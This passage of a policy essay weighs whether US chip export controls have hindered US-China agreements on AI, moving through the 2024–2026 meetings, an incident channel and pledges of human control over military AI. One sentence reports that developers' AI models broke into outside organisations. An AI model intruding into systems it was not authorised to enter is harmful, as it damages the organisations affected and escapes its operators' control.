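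Beijing has good reasons to doubt that Washington would keep a deal. Washington reversed itself on the H20 within a few months in 2025, and Congress could overrule a president who made a deal. MacCarthy lists several measures in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and the MATCH Act would push allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment. Leaders of both parties in the House seemed receptive to such measures. Nicholas Burns, Biden's ambassador to China, wanted a "complete ban" on advanced chip sales.

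The Huang scandal strengthened support for all this, although it had nothing to do with China's conduct in the AI talks. A Chinese negotiator would have to assume that Washington could reverse a concession because of domestic politics, even if China kept every promise. Washington has similar doubts about China, as McGuire's complaints about China's arms control record show.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

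Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, a month after BIS tightened the chip rules. Their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI and raised China's misuse of the technology. The Chinese wanted the United Nations to take the main role in governing AI and protested American restrictions on their industry.

Chips were therefore in dispute at the first meeting. Both governments called the exchange constructive, but they announced no agreement and held no second round while Biden was in office. The dispute may have contributed to that, and the vague agenda may have too, since neither delegation had come to negotiate a text.

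Other cooperation continued. Each country backed the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations that year. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi complained there about American technology restrictions, but both governments still published the statement. It included no inspections or definitions, and neither government gave up anything it was known to want. BIS extended the chip controls to memory 16 days after the meeting.

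### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, when both governments were still thinking about Mythos. According to the news site Domino Theory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a fairly narrow request for a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He also said that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as America was.

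The leaders discussed shared safety standards but signed nothing on AI. A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that there would be a dialogue. It said the purpose was for AI to contribute to "the progress of human civilization" and the welfare of the international community, and did not mention non-state actors.

The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said afterwards that the two sides had not discussed chip export controls, as Stan reports. They did discuss minerals. The White House said that China would address American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, but the South Korean outlet fnnews (2026) found no specific agreement behind that statement. The Heritage Foundation (2026) noted that neither side had announced new export controls or tariffs.

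McGuire had warned that China would use American interest in safety talks to extract concessions on chips. If Greer's account is right, that did not happen in Beijing. Keeping chips out of the discussion made it easier to agree on a dialogue but also ruled out the exchange Mallaby wants, in which Washington would loosen the controls in return for safety rules.

Talks can be useful even without an agreement. Former American officials argued in July that the dialogue would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). China would presumably learn something about the United States too.

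### Washington, September 2026

Trade negotiators prepared for the next meeting. On 20 September, Bessent and Greer met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York for economic talks that also covered AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Having trade negotiators handle AI is risky because a quarrel over tariffs could easily spread to talks on AI safety. But the same officials would be well placed to exchange chips for safety rules if their leaders ever wanted to.

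Xi's state visit, from 23 to 25 September, produced the most concrete result so far. The two governments set up an AI dialogue, planned its next exchange for November and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of results, includes all of these. The White House's wording on the dialogue and the channel, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical, except that it calls AI "super intelligence".

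An incident channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. American developers disclosed in July that their models had broken into outside organisations. If such a model entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might take the intrusion for an attack by the US government. A quick warning could help correct that impression. But the channel does not require either side to build less powerful models or to let inspectors look at them.

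Xi and Trump sounded quite different on limits for AI. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, and The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described him as somewhat open to setting boundaries. Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is" and was reluctant to add guardrails. Earlier that month he had told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

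China also stood in the way. Xi proposed no specific limit in his public remarks, and China's foreign ministry had recently dismissed American companies' call for a slowdown as fearmongering. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together.

China had criticised the chip controls before the summit, but its list of the summit's results does not mention them. Days later, China called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). At least in public, Beijing did not make the dialogue conditional on lifting the controls.

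### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent set out the American aims for the third meeting on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

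Six days later, the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented computing power. China accused the United States of abusing export controls and promised "necessary measures". As one such measure, it could restore its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony by letting the suspension expire as scheduled on 27 November.

Trump and Xi met as planned on 19 November, for about an hour. Xi called for the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination on AI safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. MacCarthy's prediction was more accurate than Thorbecke's, at least about the meeting.

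Bessent announced a more specific result the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. That would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's report does not mention military AI, so the claim rests on the American account. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Each country's armed forces could also interpret "major" in the way that suits them.

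It is less clear whether the presidents discussed chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that Trump had taken a "very firm line" and that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy. Xinhua's account does not mention chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the chip disputes as unresolved.

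The November exchange on AI was due around the same time. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks mentions such a session or any agreement on testing models. If the new chip rule did damage, it may have been to the technical work, where officials can share less without either president cancelling anything.

### Chip rules and agreements side by side

If the controls seriously obstructed agreement, the two governments should have achieved more when Washington loosened them than when it tightened them.

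| Period | Change in the chip rules | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | Tightened a month before the leaders met | Agreement to start talks |
| November–December 2024 | Tightened 16 days after the leaders met | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| January–May 2026 | H200 sales allowed | Agreement to start a new dialogue |
| September 2026 | None announced at the summit | Incident channel and a further exchange in November |
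| November 2026 | Tightened three days before the leaders met | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent |

The United States and China reached modest agreements both after Washington tightened chip controls and after it loosened them, much as the superpowers negotiated arms treaties while CoCom's embargo stayed in place. Controls have not prevented talks about incidents, military use or non-state actors. But none of these agreements limits how powerful an AI system either country may build.

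The lack of a pattern may not mean much. China had its own reasons not to cancel, since it was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit in November and wanted to show that it could keep relations with Washington steady. Retaliation can also come later. And Beijing mostly declined to use the largest concession in the table, on the H200, so it is a poor test of what a welcome concession might achieve.

The agreements so far are also the kind that chip controls are least likely to affect. A hotline doesn't restrict either side's AI industry. A cap on training would require China to stop trying to catch up while the United States withheld the chips it needs to do so. Inspectors would also have to enter factories that China built partly to escape American pressure. Distrust about chips could therefore prevent a training cap without harming agreements like a hotline.

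### Why the missing agreement proves little

The absence of any limit on AI development after five meetings is only weak evidence that the controls do harm, because such limits would be unlikely with or without the controls. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each meeting would have a 10% chance of producing a limit if the controls did no harm, and a 5% chance if they did. Five meetings would then end without a limit 59% of the time in the first case and 77% of the time in the second. Someone who began by thinking there was a 50% chance that the controls do harm should raise that estimate only to about 57%.

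There is also no period without controls to use for comparison. BIS imposed the first rules 19 months before the Geneva meeting. Governments had little reason to discuss limits on advanced AI before those rules, which came a month before ChatGPT's release. By 2026 much else had changed too, including the American president, the abilities of the models and China's own chip industry.

Trump's attitude makes the comparison even harder. If the US government does not want limits on its own developers, there will be no agreement, whether or not the controls have made China less willing to accept one. To find out how much harm the controls do, an American government would have to offer a specific limit that bound its own companies and see whether China refused it because of the controls. No administration has publicly made that offer.

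The next few months may show more clearly than the last few whether chip controls make an agreement harder to reach. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and data centres with large Chinese customers need American licences by mid-February. If the two governments agree on shared tests for dangerous models while the licensing rule takes effect, the critics' case will look considerably weaker. Critics will have their first clear example if China suspends the dialogue and cites the rule.
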